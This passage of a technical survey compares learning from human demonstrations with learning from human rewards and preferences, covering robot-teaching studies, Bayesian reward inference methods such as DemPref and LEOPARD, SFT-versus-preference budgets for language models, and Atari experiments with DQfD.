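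Participants used reward much as the algorithm assumed, praising most correct actions and punishing most incorrect ones. Some gave up or changed their strategy when they saw no improvement. When naming actions, several participants corrected the robot too late, so it linked the correction to the wrong situation. Suay and the other researchers, who knew the algorithms, could teach the task with any of the three methods in ten minutes, so the ranking may hold only for beginners.

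Participants who gave more guidance tended to train more accurate robots, with a correlation of 0.35 for rewards and 0.64 for named actions. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in accuracy associated with the amount of guidance, which is 12 percent for rewards and 41 percent for named actions. Suay mistakenly interprets the 0.64 as meaning that demonstrations account for 64 percent of the improvement. The correlations also do not show that more guidance caused the better results, since participants may have taught more when they saw the robot learning. Participants' ratings of how well the robot had learned matched its accuracy more closely when they named actions (0.39) than when they gave rewards (0.16), so trainers who watch an agent while rewarding it can apparently still misjudge how good it is.

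### Suggesting an action or judging one

A person can also help an agent choose its next action without taking control. In an earlier experiment with the same robot, Suay measured how much such hints help when added to reward. Training stopped once the robot had sorted three objects into each of two cups without help. All runs therefore ended at roughly the same performance, so the results are points on an equal-performance curve.

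| Average over three runs | Minutes | Robot actions | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version, reward only | 18 | 135 | 0 |
| Simple version, reward and hints | 14 | 82 | 44 |
| Complex version, reward only | 55 | 367 | 0 |
| Complex version, reward and hints | 31 | 201 | 114 |

The simple version had 360 states and the complex one 6,480. One hint saved about 1.2 robot actions in the simple version and 1.5 in the complex one, so hints became somewhat more valuable as the task grew. These rates are rough, since each row covers only three runs, and Suay taught every run. They also count the robot's actions rather than the teacher's judgements. The two counts differ because the teacher stopped commenting when the robot was doing well.

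Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied the quality of the advice itself. They divided 20 students with no experience of machine learning into two groups of ten and explained the best strategy for Mountain Car to all of them. One group suggested the agent's next action, left or right, and the agent always obeyed. The other group said whether the agent's last action had been right or wrong, which added 1 to the game's own reward or subtracted 1 from it. Participants had half a second per step to respond and could stop whenever they liked.

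Those who suggested actions were almost twice as accurate, and they gave advice on more than twice as many steps. The difference in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 14.6). The evidence on how much advice people gave is weaker. Bignold and colleagues set their threshold for significance at p = 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of their results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in the number of steps is significant (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps with advice is not (p = 0.11).

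Slow reactions may account for much of the difference in accuracy. In Mountain Car, the right direction usually stays the same for many steps, so "left" is still good advice if it arrives a step late. But a late "wrong" applies to a different action, because an untrained agent keeps changing direction. Consistent with this, the suggestions were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the right direction changes. Late suggestions would also be inaccurate in a task where the best action changes at every step. Unlike TAMER, the experiment did not adjust for delay. The study measured only the advice, not how much the agents learned from it. An earlier comparison with simulated teachers found that suggestions helped the agent more in most cases.

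Most participants in both groups were happy with how long they had spent teaching. Mental effort is harder to equalise than time. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons found that mental load and ease of use differ significantly between ways of teaching, and they note that this can affect the quality of the data people provide. Ten minutes of demonstrating may therefore tire a person more or less than ten minutes of judging, and if people teach worse when tired, the results will partly reflect the difference in fatigue.

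### Two agents that have to cooperate

Feedback did better than demonstrations in a study of teamwork. In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, Verma and Acar built a game in which two agents each control a cannon and shoot at descending spaceships. A ship takes 160 hits, so one cannon can hardly destroy it alone. The reward also depends on how evenly the agents share the work. They get 10 points each if each lands half the hits, but if one lands three quarters, they get 7.5 and 2.5, so the total falls from 20 to 10.

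All the agents played 150 games. In one experiment, a volunteer pressed a key when the agents were cooperating, which gave them an extra point of reward. Agents that had this feedback for only the first 10 or 20 games did no better than agents without it. Those that had it for 30 games or more did better, and after 60 games of feedback they earned nearly twice the average reward. In the other experiment, two people recorded up to 200,000 steps of their own play. Agents that learned equally from these recordings and from their own experience improved modestly, and agents that learned only from the recordings did not cooperate at all.

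Feedback plausibly had the advantage because a person can reward the agents as soon as both aim at the same ship, while the game rewards them only once a ship is destroyed. But the agents also received the game's reward throughout, so the experiment does not show what human feedback can do alone. The feedback came from one person, and Verma and Acar obtained the results for 10 to 60 games by saving copies of the agents at different points in the same training run.

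The failure of the agents trained only on recordings is weak evidence about imitation. These agents used the recorded steps and scores to estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action. They did not copy the players' actions or infer a reward from the recordings, although Verma and Acar describe the method as inverse RL. Good players seldom make bad moves, so the recordings contain little evidence that those moves are bad, and the agents may have overestimated their value. The two experiments also did not match human effort. The person giving feedback watched a slowed-down game and could pause to rest, and Verma and Acar do not report how many hours either kind of teaching took.

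### A fixed budget for language models

Raghavendra and colleagues compared language models trained on the same number of examples but with different mixes of demonstrations and preferences. In their main experiments, demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the examples, and preferences made up the rest. They did more than 1,000 training runs, each with 100 to 20,000 examples, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics.

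With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the budget grew, the best results came from using a larger share of it, but not all, for preferences. Smaller models trained only on preferences improved little or not at all on any task. Larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but made only modest progress in mathematics.

Further runs showed that a small share of demonstrations is enough to avoid this failure. With the total fixed at 10,000 examples, Raghavendra and colleagues made 10 percent, 1 percent or none of them demonstrations. Using up to a tenth of the examples as demonstrations improved performance by 15 to 20 percent on tests such as GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. They also read 50 of the models' answers. The original model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when told to work step by step. After training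 on preferences alone, it sometimes wrote out steps, but not in the required format. With 1,000 demonstrations, it wrote out steps in that format reliably enough for training on preferences to improve its answers.

The training method explains part of this. DPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and step-by-step answers were far from what the original model wrote. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. SFT moves the starting point, after which training on preferences can make smaller changes. For mathematics, the number of preferences needed to reach the same performance rises steeply as the number of demonstrations approaches zero.

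These results are based on equal prices for a demonstration and a preference. Raghavendra and colleagues also recalculated the results for price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending heavily on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a preference. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

The preference data may lead the experiments to underestimate both what reward can do and what it costs. The preferences were fixed before training, so the model did not get the practice on its own answers that had helped Swamy and colleagues' models write better summaries. Each preference also comes with two complete answers, and the better one could serve as a demonstration, but the usual price of a preference covers only a person's judgement, not the writing of the answers.

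A successor study, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), simulates budgets in which a demonstration costs at least as much as a preference. For mathematics and the Llama models, the range of good splits between the two stayed stable across plausible prices, so a developer could look for a split on a small model and reuse it on a larger one. The exact split mattered less as demonstrations became more expensive.

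The price of feedback depends far more on whether the judge is a human or a machine than on whether humans give demonstrations or preferences. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 for each preference from GPT-4o, about one six-hundredth of the human price. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and machine-generated preferences at equal cost in dollars. Machine-generated preferences achieved high win rates with as little as $200 to $400. Human preferences matched them for helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and did not match them for summarisation at any budget tested. One widely used source of human preferences also did substantially worse than another, even after the researchers removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter. An exchange rate measured with one group of annotators may therefore not hold for another.

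### Conditions that favoured each method

Demonstrations worked better when the agent started with little skill, the session was short and the teachers were beginners. Reward became more useful once the agent did things worth judging, after it had received hints from a person, practised for many games or learned from example answers. The speed of the task also matters, because a person can take their time comparing two summaries but has only half a second to judge a moving car.

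The evidence for these conditions comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. The robot experiment with 31 people gave both methods the same number of minutes but used different learning algorithms. The pilot study used similar algorithms but had too few students in one of the orders in which the methods were tried. The language-model experiments used equal numbers of examples, although reading two answers and writing one take different amounts of work. A fairer test would use the same learner for both methods, balance the order in which teachers use them, train every agent to the same level, and record each teacher's time and strain. None of these experiments did all four, so they cannot show how many hours of judging are generally equivalent to an hour of demonstrating.

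## Inferring one reward function from both

A person who has demonstrated a task can also say which of two attempts at it she prefers. If her demonstration and her preference reflect the same goal, an agent can treat both as evidence about one unknown reward function.

### Multiplying the evidence

The agent starts with a probability for each candidate reward. When the person shows or chooses something, the agent multiplies each probability by a likelihood, which is the chance that someone with that reward would have done the same. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the reward of a trajectory is w · f(τ), where f(τ) lists its features and w their weights, this gives

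P(w | data) ∝ P(w) × Πᵢ [exp(β_D w · f(τᵢ)) / Z(w)] × Πⱼ [1 / (1 + exp(−β_P w · (f(τⱼ⁺) − f(τⱼ⁻))))].

The product over i covers the demonstrations and uses the maximum-entropy formula, with Z(w) summing over all possible trajectories as before. The product over j covers the preferences and uses the Bradley–Terry model, where τⱼ⁺ is the trajectory the person chose and τⱼ⁻ is the one she rejected. The parameters β_D and β_P set how reliable the demonstrations and preferences are assumed to be. A value of zero means the person's choices are assumed to be random, so they provide no information about the reward, while a high value means they are assumed to be almost free of error.

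Suppose a robot arm starts with three possible reward functions, all equally likely. A person demonstrates shelving a cup quickly without bumping into anything. She then watches two clips and prefers a slow run without collisions to a fast one that hits a chair.

| Candidate reward | Likelihood of the demonstration | Probability after it | Likelihood of the preference | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
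| Shelve cups quickly | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Shelve cups without hitting furniture | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Keep the arm still | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

The demonstration nearly rules out the third reward but leaves the other two tied, and the preference breaks the tie. The demonstration alone would reduce the robot's uncertainty by 0.27 bits and the preference alone by 0.19 bits. Together they reduce it by 0.53 bits, slightly more than the sum, so here they are complements. If the person had instead compared a run that shelves a cup with one in which the arm stays still, her answer would have counted against the same reward as the demonstration did, and the tie would have remained. A preference can therefore replace or complement a demonstration in inferring the goal, depending on which candidate rewards it separates.

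### One demonstration, then questions

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) builds a method called DemPref on this calculation. The robot roughly estimates the weights from demonstrations, then refines the estimate by showing the person pairs of trajectories and asking which is better. DemPref omits Z(w), which avoids summing over every possible trajectory, but the calculation then no longer compares the demonstration with what else the person could have done. If the arm stays far from an obstacle in every possible trajectory, the shortened formula still counts that distance as evidence that she wants it.

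In simulation, Palan and colleagues measured how closely the inferred weights matched the true ones. With one demonstration and 10 preferences, DemPref was as accurate as 30 preferences alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task, and 20 in a reaching task for a Fetch robot arm. The first demonstration therefore replaced 20, 25 and 10 preferences respectively.

Demonstrations after the first helped much less. Three worked better than one for the spacecraft, helped only early on in the driving task, and did worse than one for the robot arm. Good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and Palan and colleagues explain that several poor ones concentrate the probability on the wrong weights, which later answers have to correct. The exchange rate on the equal-performance curve therefore falls steeply after the first demonstration and can even become negative.

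They then asked 15 people, none of whom had used the system before, to train a real Fetch arm. The arm had to get close to a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 preference questions, steering the arm from a keyboard. Palan and colleagues had chosen these amounts because they gave a simulated user about the same accuracy, so for that user, four extra demonstrations were worth 15 preferences. (This rate is rough, since extra demonstrations had done harm in the other simulation of the same arm.)

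Human participants judged that the robot trained with preferences did the task better, and they would rather use that system again (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled with the keyboard. Their demonstrations also led the other robot to put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test, where the block stood closer to the arm, that robot sometimes did not reach for the goal.

The study shows that questions can replace most of the demonstrations, but it had no group that used preferences alone, so it doesn't show whether the one remaining demonstration was necessary. Participants also did not find the mixed system easier to use (p = 0.30). Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting.

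A demonstration can also be one of the options in a question. In a variant called iterated correction, the person ranks her original demonstration and two new trajectories, and the best of the three carries over to the next round. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In the driving task, matching 10 of these questions took far more than 25 ordinary ones after a poor demonstration, but only about 20 after a good one. Asking for a full ranking also made each question more informative. In a separate test without demonstrations, the agent learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five.

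### Choosing what to ask for

Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so with a fixed set of demonstrations and answers, it does not matter which came first. The order matters when the robot chooses its own questions, because what it has already learned affects which questions are useful.

DemPref originally chose questions whose answers were as hard as possible to predict. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, which extends the method, proves that a question with two identical clips is a perfect choice by this standard, although the answer would tell the robot nothing. Questions can also be nearly as useless in practice, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The extension instead chooses the question with the greatest information gain,

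I = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w),

where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be herself if her reward were w. A good question is therefore one that the robot can't answer but the person can answer easily. In tests with 15 people in simulations and 12 with the Fetch arm, participants found these questions significantly easier.

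In the example of the robot arm with three candidate rewards, a demonstration changes which question is best to ask. Suppose the arm can ask one of two questions. The first is whether the person prefers that it shelve a cup or stay still. Someone with either of the first two rewards would choose shelving the cup with probability 0.9, and someone with the third would choose it with probability 0.1. The second is whether she prefers the slow, clean run or the quick, clumsy one.

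| Question | Bits gained before the demonstration | Bits gained after it |
|---|---|---|
| Shelve a cup or stay still? | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Slow and clean or quick and clumsy? | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Before the demonstration, the robot would ask whether to shelve cups at all. The demonstration mostly answers that question, so much of the person's answer would be redundant. After the demonstration, the robot asks about the furniture instead.

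*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives a general proof that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as ending with them. The proof assumes that the person would give the same demonstration whether asked first or last. For a single question, the conclusion follows because a robot that has seen the demonstration can still ask whatever it would have asked without it. The argument seems less complete for a series of questions, since the robot picks each one by looking only one step ahead, and the best next question does not always begin the best series.

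Simulations support the rule but suggest that it matters little. In four tasks, each with 100 simulated users, one demonstration followed by 15 questions consistently gave more accurate weights than the same demonstration added after the questions, but the differences were small. Leaving out the demonstration reduced accuracy much more than adding it last, especially when few questions had been asked. The test used only one demonstration because more would have made the difference between the two orders even smaller.

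The robot can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. If each question carries a penalty c, the robot picks the question with the largest I − c and stops once that value is negative. Uncertainty about the weights normally falls with each answer, so later questions tend to be worth less. With a penalty of 0.2 bits per question, the arm would ask about the furniture after the demonstration but not about staying still. Someone still has to decide how many seconds of a person's time a bit is worth. The calculation also counts information about weights that would never change what the robot does.

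The proof covers demonstrations that the robot receives without asking for them. But a robot could also request a particular demonstration, for instance by putting the box in the corridor and asking the person to walk to the door again. It would then be choosing the demonstration as deliberately as it chooses a comparison. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* acknowledges that when the robot can request several kinds of guidance, the best order may depend on how much each reveals and what it costs. A designer could in principle calculate I − c for both a demonstration and a preference, and request whichever has the higher value.

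### Training one reward model on everything

DemPref assumes that the designer knows the relevant features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A neural network can learn the features along with the reward, but then nobody can list all the possible rewards or sum over all the trajectories a demonstrator might have chosen.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid that sum by comparing demonstrations only with behaviour the agent has actually produced. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a good demonstration as better than all of the agent's own trajectories and a failed one as worse. The probability that a trajectory τ comes out on top is

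exp(βR(τ)) / (exp(βR(τ)) + Σ exp(βR(τ′))),

where the sum covers every trajectory τ′ that the feedback ranks below τ. If there is only one such trajectory, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so preferences and demonstrations fit into a single loss. If every probability in the loss is above one half, the reward model agrees with every ranking, because exp(βR(τ)) is then larger than the whole sum and therefore larger than each of its terms.

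The assumption that a demonstration is better than anything the agent does becomes false once the agent outperforms the demonstrator. The loss then lowers the reward for the agent's better behaviour. Brown and colleagues had the opposite problem in Cliff Walking, a game in which the agent can fall off a cliff, because the agent's early attempts were often as bad as the failed demonstrations. They therefore dropped the rule that failed demonstrations rank below the agent's own behaviour.

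LEOPARD beat two other methods in all four simulated tasks. One of those methods was the common approach of learning a reward from demonstrations first and then adjusting it with preferences. Brown and colleagues also measured how many preferences alone, and how many demonstrations alone, gave moderately good performance, and then tried half of each. If the two full amounts perform equally well and the half-and-half mixture does better, the equal-performance curve bends as it does for complements. The half-and-half mixture did best in Half Cheetah, a running task. Demonstrations alone did best in Lunar Lander and Ant, and a mixture that also included failed demonstrations did best in Cliff Walking. Brown and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy, but preferences combined with good demonstrations did consistently well.

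When a language model learns from the two signals in stages, with SFT first and then RL on a reward model, the final policy is

π(a | s) ∝ π_SFT(a | s) exp(r(s, a) / β).

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, object that the reward r in this formula depends on the preferences alone, so the demonstrations cannot correct its errors. They propose training the reward on both, by maximising

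α L₁(π_r) + L₂(r).

L₂ is the average log-likelihood of the preferences. L₁ is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations under π_r, the best policy for the reward r, so L₁ is high only if that policy behaves like the demonstrators. Setting α to 0 gives the separate reward model again. Setting it to the number of demonstrations divided by the number of preferences gives the two terms the weights that follow from Bayes' theorem.

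Suppose a question has two equally good answers. Ten demonstrators split evenly between them, and one annotator mistakenly marks the first as better. If a reward model is trained only on that preference, with no limit on the size of its rewards, the gap between the two answers' rewards grows without end, and RL then chooses the first answer every time. With joint training, α = 10 and equal reliability for both signals, the mistaken preference counts as one more demonstration of the first answer, so the policy chooses it 6 times in 11 (about 55 percent). Demonstrations can correct the most when good preferences are scarce, and Li and colleagues report that joint training outperformed the staged method on language models and simulated robots especially in that case.

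### What each signal leaves open

With a single reward model, researchers can see which parts of the reward each signal determines. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a network that estimates the reward of every state and the uncertainty of that estimate. It learns from demonstrations, preferences, ratings and stop signals, each with its own likelihood. A second network estimates Q-values, because the method treats a demonstration as a series of choices, each with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). An extra term in the training objective keeps the two networks consistent by matching the reward for a step to the difference between the Q-value before it and the discounted Q-value after it.

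In one example, the agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid. Two demonstrations gave the model precise reward estimates along the expert's path but left much of the rest of the grid undetermined. With 256 preferences, the estimates covered more of the grid but were too high for some squares that agents often crossed on the way to better ones. This is probably because the person judges a whole clip, so any square that often appears in the preferred clips can share the credit. Combining demonstrations and preferences with 128 ratings brought the estimate close to the true reward.

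Baur and colleagues then trained agents on the inferred rewards. A score of 100 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward, and 0 means it did no better than random behaviour.

| Task | Preferences | Demonstrations | Both | All four signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 77.1 | 95.3 |
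| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 75.6 | 93.5 |

All four signals together did well in every task, but adding preferences to demonstrations beat the better of the two only in CartPole, even though the combined model received more guidance in total. Combining the two seems to help more by protecting against a choice of the worse signal than by adding complementary information. In five of the six tasks, the pair did about as well as its better member, and a designer may not know in advance which one that will be. On the grid with a trap, a designer who relied on the single demonstration would have scored 46.5. In Lunar Lander, however, adding 256 preferences to 32 demonstrations lowered the score by 40 points.

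The Bayesian approach did better than training separate reward models and averaging them. Averaging scored 54.9 on the grid with a cliff and 59.9 in Lunar Lander. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* had also tried averaging, with six kinds of simulated feedback and 10,000 items of each. The average matched the best single kind in Half Cheetah, but in Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind and sometimes worse. Separately trained models can put the same goal on different scales. If one gives rewards from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, their unweighted average mostly follows the second. A joint model puts all the signals on one scale.

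### How the combination goes wrong

The result depends heavily on the reliability parameters. In the example with three candidates, someone with the second reward is four times as likely to prefer the clean run as someone with the first. With the same single answer, tripling β_P raises this ratio to 4³, or 64, and the probability of the second reward from 0.74 to 0.91. If the person clicked without looking, the true likelihood of the answer is 0.5 under every candidate, and the tie at 0.46 should have remained.

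A signal's reliability, β, cannot be estimated from that kind of signal alone without further assumptions, because doubling β and halving all the reward weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Designers therefore often set the reliability parameters by hand. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* used 0.02 for demonstrations in most of its experiments, and 0.2 where an error-free simulated user supplied them. Baur and colleagues say that their method removes the need to choose weights for the different signals. It has no explicit weights, but the reliability parameters still affect how much each signal counts. Baur and colleagues note that these parameters could also be learned, given plausible assumptions about how people err.

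Baur and colleagues tested what happens when these parameters are badly wrong by making one signal almost random while the model still treated it as reliable. With all four signals, random preferences lowered the score from 100 to about 90 on both grids they report in detail. Random demonstrations lowered it to 38 on the grid with a cliff and to 50 on the one with sparse reward. Every pair of signals without demonstrations had scored at least 70 on both grids, so having no demonstrations seems better than trusting bad ones. However, the scores with random demonstrations have standard errors of 13 and 17 points.

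Demonstrations may be the weak point because, in the model's product, a demonstration contributes one factor for every step, while a preference contributes only one in total. A demonstration of 50 steps can therefore outweigh many preferences, and if it is bad, all 50 factors may be misleading. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* instead compared each demonstration as a whole with random behaviour. In that paper, noise weakened the match with the true reward less for demonstrations than for ratings or comparisons, although demonstrations gave a poorer match to begin with. It also used a different kind of noise, so the two experiments do not show whether the way demonstrations are counted caused the difference.

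One signal can also outweigh the other simply because there is more of it. Suppose a person tends to prefer shorter clips whatever they show, and each of her answers makes the wrong reward twice as likely relative to the right one. After ten answers, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward. A demonstration that favours the right one by 6 to 1 reduces this only to about 171 to 1. The formula treats the ten answers as independent evidence, even though the same bias affects them all. The same thing can happen with several demonstrations that share a flaw. LEOPARD weights each signal by how much data there is, which does not prevent this. A lower β for the larger signal would reduce the damage, but the designer would have to suspect the bias to know to lower it.

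The hardest case is when the two signals reflect different goals. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* cites research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Suppose the candidate rewards are for bold, moderate and timid driving, all equally likely at first. Under these rewards, in that order, a person's demonstrations have likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, and her preferences have likelihoods of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying the likelihoods and normalizing gives moderate driving a probability of 60 percent, although it was not the most likely reward under either signal alone. This is sensible if both signals are noisy evidence of one goal. But if she drives boldly out of habit and wants the car to be timid, the answer is wrong, and collecting more of both signals in the same proportion would make the agent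 more certain of it.

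## Training on demonstrations first, then on reward, or on both at once

An agent that has inferred a reward function from demonstrations and human reward still has to learn how to earn that reward. If it uses the demonstrations only as evidence about the goal, it has to rediscover through exploration the good actions they already showed. Many systems therefore also train the policy directly on the demonstrations, either before training on reward or alongside it.

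### The usual sequence

The agent begins by imitating the demonstrations. It then acts, and people compare or rate what it does. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and RL trains the policy to earn more predicted reward. The steps after imitation can be repeated so that the reward model stays accurate as the agent's behaviour changes.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why demonstrations come before reward in terms of who produced the trajectories. Trajectories from outside the model can teach it behaviour it would not yet reliably produce itself, while training on its own attempts corrects it in the situations it reaches. An agent that starts with its own attempts may do nothing worth rewarding, but one that has first learned to imitate fairly well succeeds often enough to learn from its results.

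### Why skill can be lost at the switch

After the switch to RL, only the reward keeps the agent from losing what it learned by imitation, and the first RL updates are often the least reliable. Many RL algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value Q(s, a). Imitation trains only the actor. Suppose the actor has learned to slow a spacecraft's fall with 60 percent thrust, and the untrained critic happens to give 20 percent thrust a higher value. The first updates then move the actor towards 20 percent. By the time the critic has learned from the crashes, the actor may no longer be able to land.

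A learned reward can cause similar damage. A reward model trained on a few hundred clips of the imitator may greatly overestimate the reward for behaviour that is rare or absent in those clips. RL will then steer the agent towards the overrated actions.

Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, in *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, tested a remedy called Cycle-of-Learning on a simulated lunar lander. People supplied the demonstrations, and the reward came from the environment. The method trains actor and critic on one weighted sum of losses,

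L = λ_BC L_BC + λ_A L_A + λ_Q L_Q,

plus a small penalty on large weights. L_BC is the squared difference between the actor's action and the demonstrator's. L_A is −Q for the actor's own action, so reducing it moves the actor towards actions the critic values. L_Q measures how far the critic's estimate is from the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent trains on this sum before it starts to act, which gives the critic some training too. Afterwards, every batch of data contains 25 percent demonstration and 75 percent of the agent's own experience.

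The table gives the average return over the whole of training, with the standard error across three runs. (For imitation alone, it gives the average over 100 test episodes.)

| Training | Average return |
|---|---|
| Cycle-of-Learning | 261.8 ± 22.5 |
| Cycle-of-Learning without the initial phase | 253.2 ± 46.5 |
| RL alone | 153.0 ± 69.5 |
| Imitation alone | −48.8 ± 27.7 |
| Imitation, then ordinary RL | −57.4 ± 50.1 |
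| Cycle-of-Learning without the imitation loss | −105.7 ± 196.9 |

Ordinary RL after imitation did no better on average than imitation alone, and worse than RL without demonstrations. Without the initial phase, the agent lagged for a few hundred thousand steps and then caught up. Leaving out the imitation loss did more harm, as that agent did well at first but then deteriorated, with several sudden collapses, even though a quarter of its data still came from the demonstrator. The long-run benefit therefore seems to come more from continuing to imitate during RL than from imitating beforehand. With three runs and such large errors, the order of the bottom three rows means little.

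Demonstrations mattered more when the reward was sparse. When the lander received its reward only at the end of each episode, RL alone made effectively no progress, while Cycle-of-Learning performed much as before. The fixed share of demonstrations also became important. A variant that instead chose its training data by the size of the critic's error broke down after about 1.3 million steps.

### Nine Atari games

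The fullest historical test of combining demonstrations with preferences is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). It used six games from earlier work and three that are hard to explore (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye). An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each. The agent never received the game's score as a reward, and a black patch covered the score on the screen.

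After imitating the demonstrations, the agent played, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips from its play, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long. The annotator could prefer one clip, call them equal or reject the pair. Once the reward model had trained on these labels, the agent trained on the demonstrations again, because part of its loss requires a reward for every recorded step. It then played for 50 million steps in rounds of 100,000, while the annotator kept labelling clips at a decreasing rate and the reward model kept training. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, which covered less than 1 percent of the agent's steps. Other schedules had a half, a quarter or a sixth as many labels.

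In most runs, a program labelled pairs of clips, preferring the one with the higher game score. These synthetic labels express the environment's reward as comparisons and involve no human judgement. In a smaller set of runs, contractors with no experience of RL gave the labels.

The policy trained with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which minimises

J(Q) = J_RL(Q) + λ₂ J_E(Q) + λ₃ J_L2(Q).

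J_RL makes the Q-values consistent with the predicted rewards, and J_L2 discourages large network weights. J_E applies only to demonstrated steps and asks the demonstrator's action a_E to beat every other action by a margin:

J_E = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where m(a) is 0 for the demonstrator's action and 1 for any other. If the demonstrated action has a value of 5 and the best alternative 4.7, the loss is 4.7 + 1 − 5 = 0.7. If the best alternative is worth 3.9, the loss is zero. Without this term, the recordings would say little about the actions that the demonstrator avoided, and the network could overrate them. Demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which training draws, for the whole run, while the agent's oldest steps made way for new ones.

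### What each signal contributed

The next table gives average scores. The agents in the preference columns were trained with 6,800 synthetic labels, and those that combined preferences with demonstrations also received automatic labels that ranked demonstrated clips above their own early play. The last column is for DQfD trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and game score |
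|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |

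Demonstrations improved performance in the three games chosen for exploration and in Q\*bert. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and more labels did not help in Hero. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In the other games, demonstrations either made no significant difference to performance or reduced it.

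Adding preferences also improved greatly on imitation alone, but Ibarz and colleagues give different counts of the games in which it helped. In their results section, demonstrations and preferences together beat imitation in eight games, all except Private Eye, and in six of those they did so in every condition, down to the fewest labels. The abstract gives seven games without naming a condition, and the discussion gives seven for about 1,000 comparisons. The counts of six and seven could both be right if, in a seventh game, only some of the combined methods won with so few labels. In Private Eye, preferences seriously harmed the imitator's performance unless the automatic labels were also present.

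The combined agents surpassed the demonstrator in Pong and Enduro, a result Ibarz and colleagues call superhuman. The human standard was low, since the game tester lost at Pong by eight points on average. Agents trained on preferences alone did as well in Pong and better in Enduro, so these two successes are due to reward rather than demonstrations. Breakout would be a third success by average score, but its scores varied widely between runs. In the other six games, the combined agents scored below the demonstrator, even though demonstrations led them to places they would never have found alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, they reached only 9 percent of the demonstrator's score.

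Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. They assumed 750 labels an hour, so 6,800 labels take about nine hours. At 15 steps a second, the demonstrations lasted from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert, averaging about 37. If the halving applies to the full nine hours, 37 minutes of play replaced about five hours of judging, or roughly eight hours of judging per hour of play. This typical rate does not hold for every game. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, no tested number of labels could replace the demonstrations, and in Enduro the demonstrations made performance worse.

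The first few demonstrations did most of the work. With 20 percent of them, typically a single episode, performance already improved significantly, and 50 percent gave scores similar to the full set. (When it is best to stop adding demonstrations is a question of its own.)

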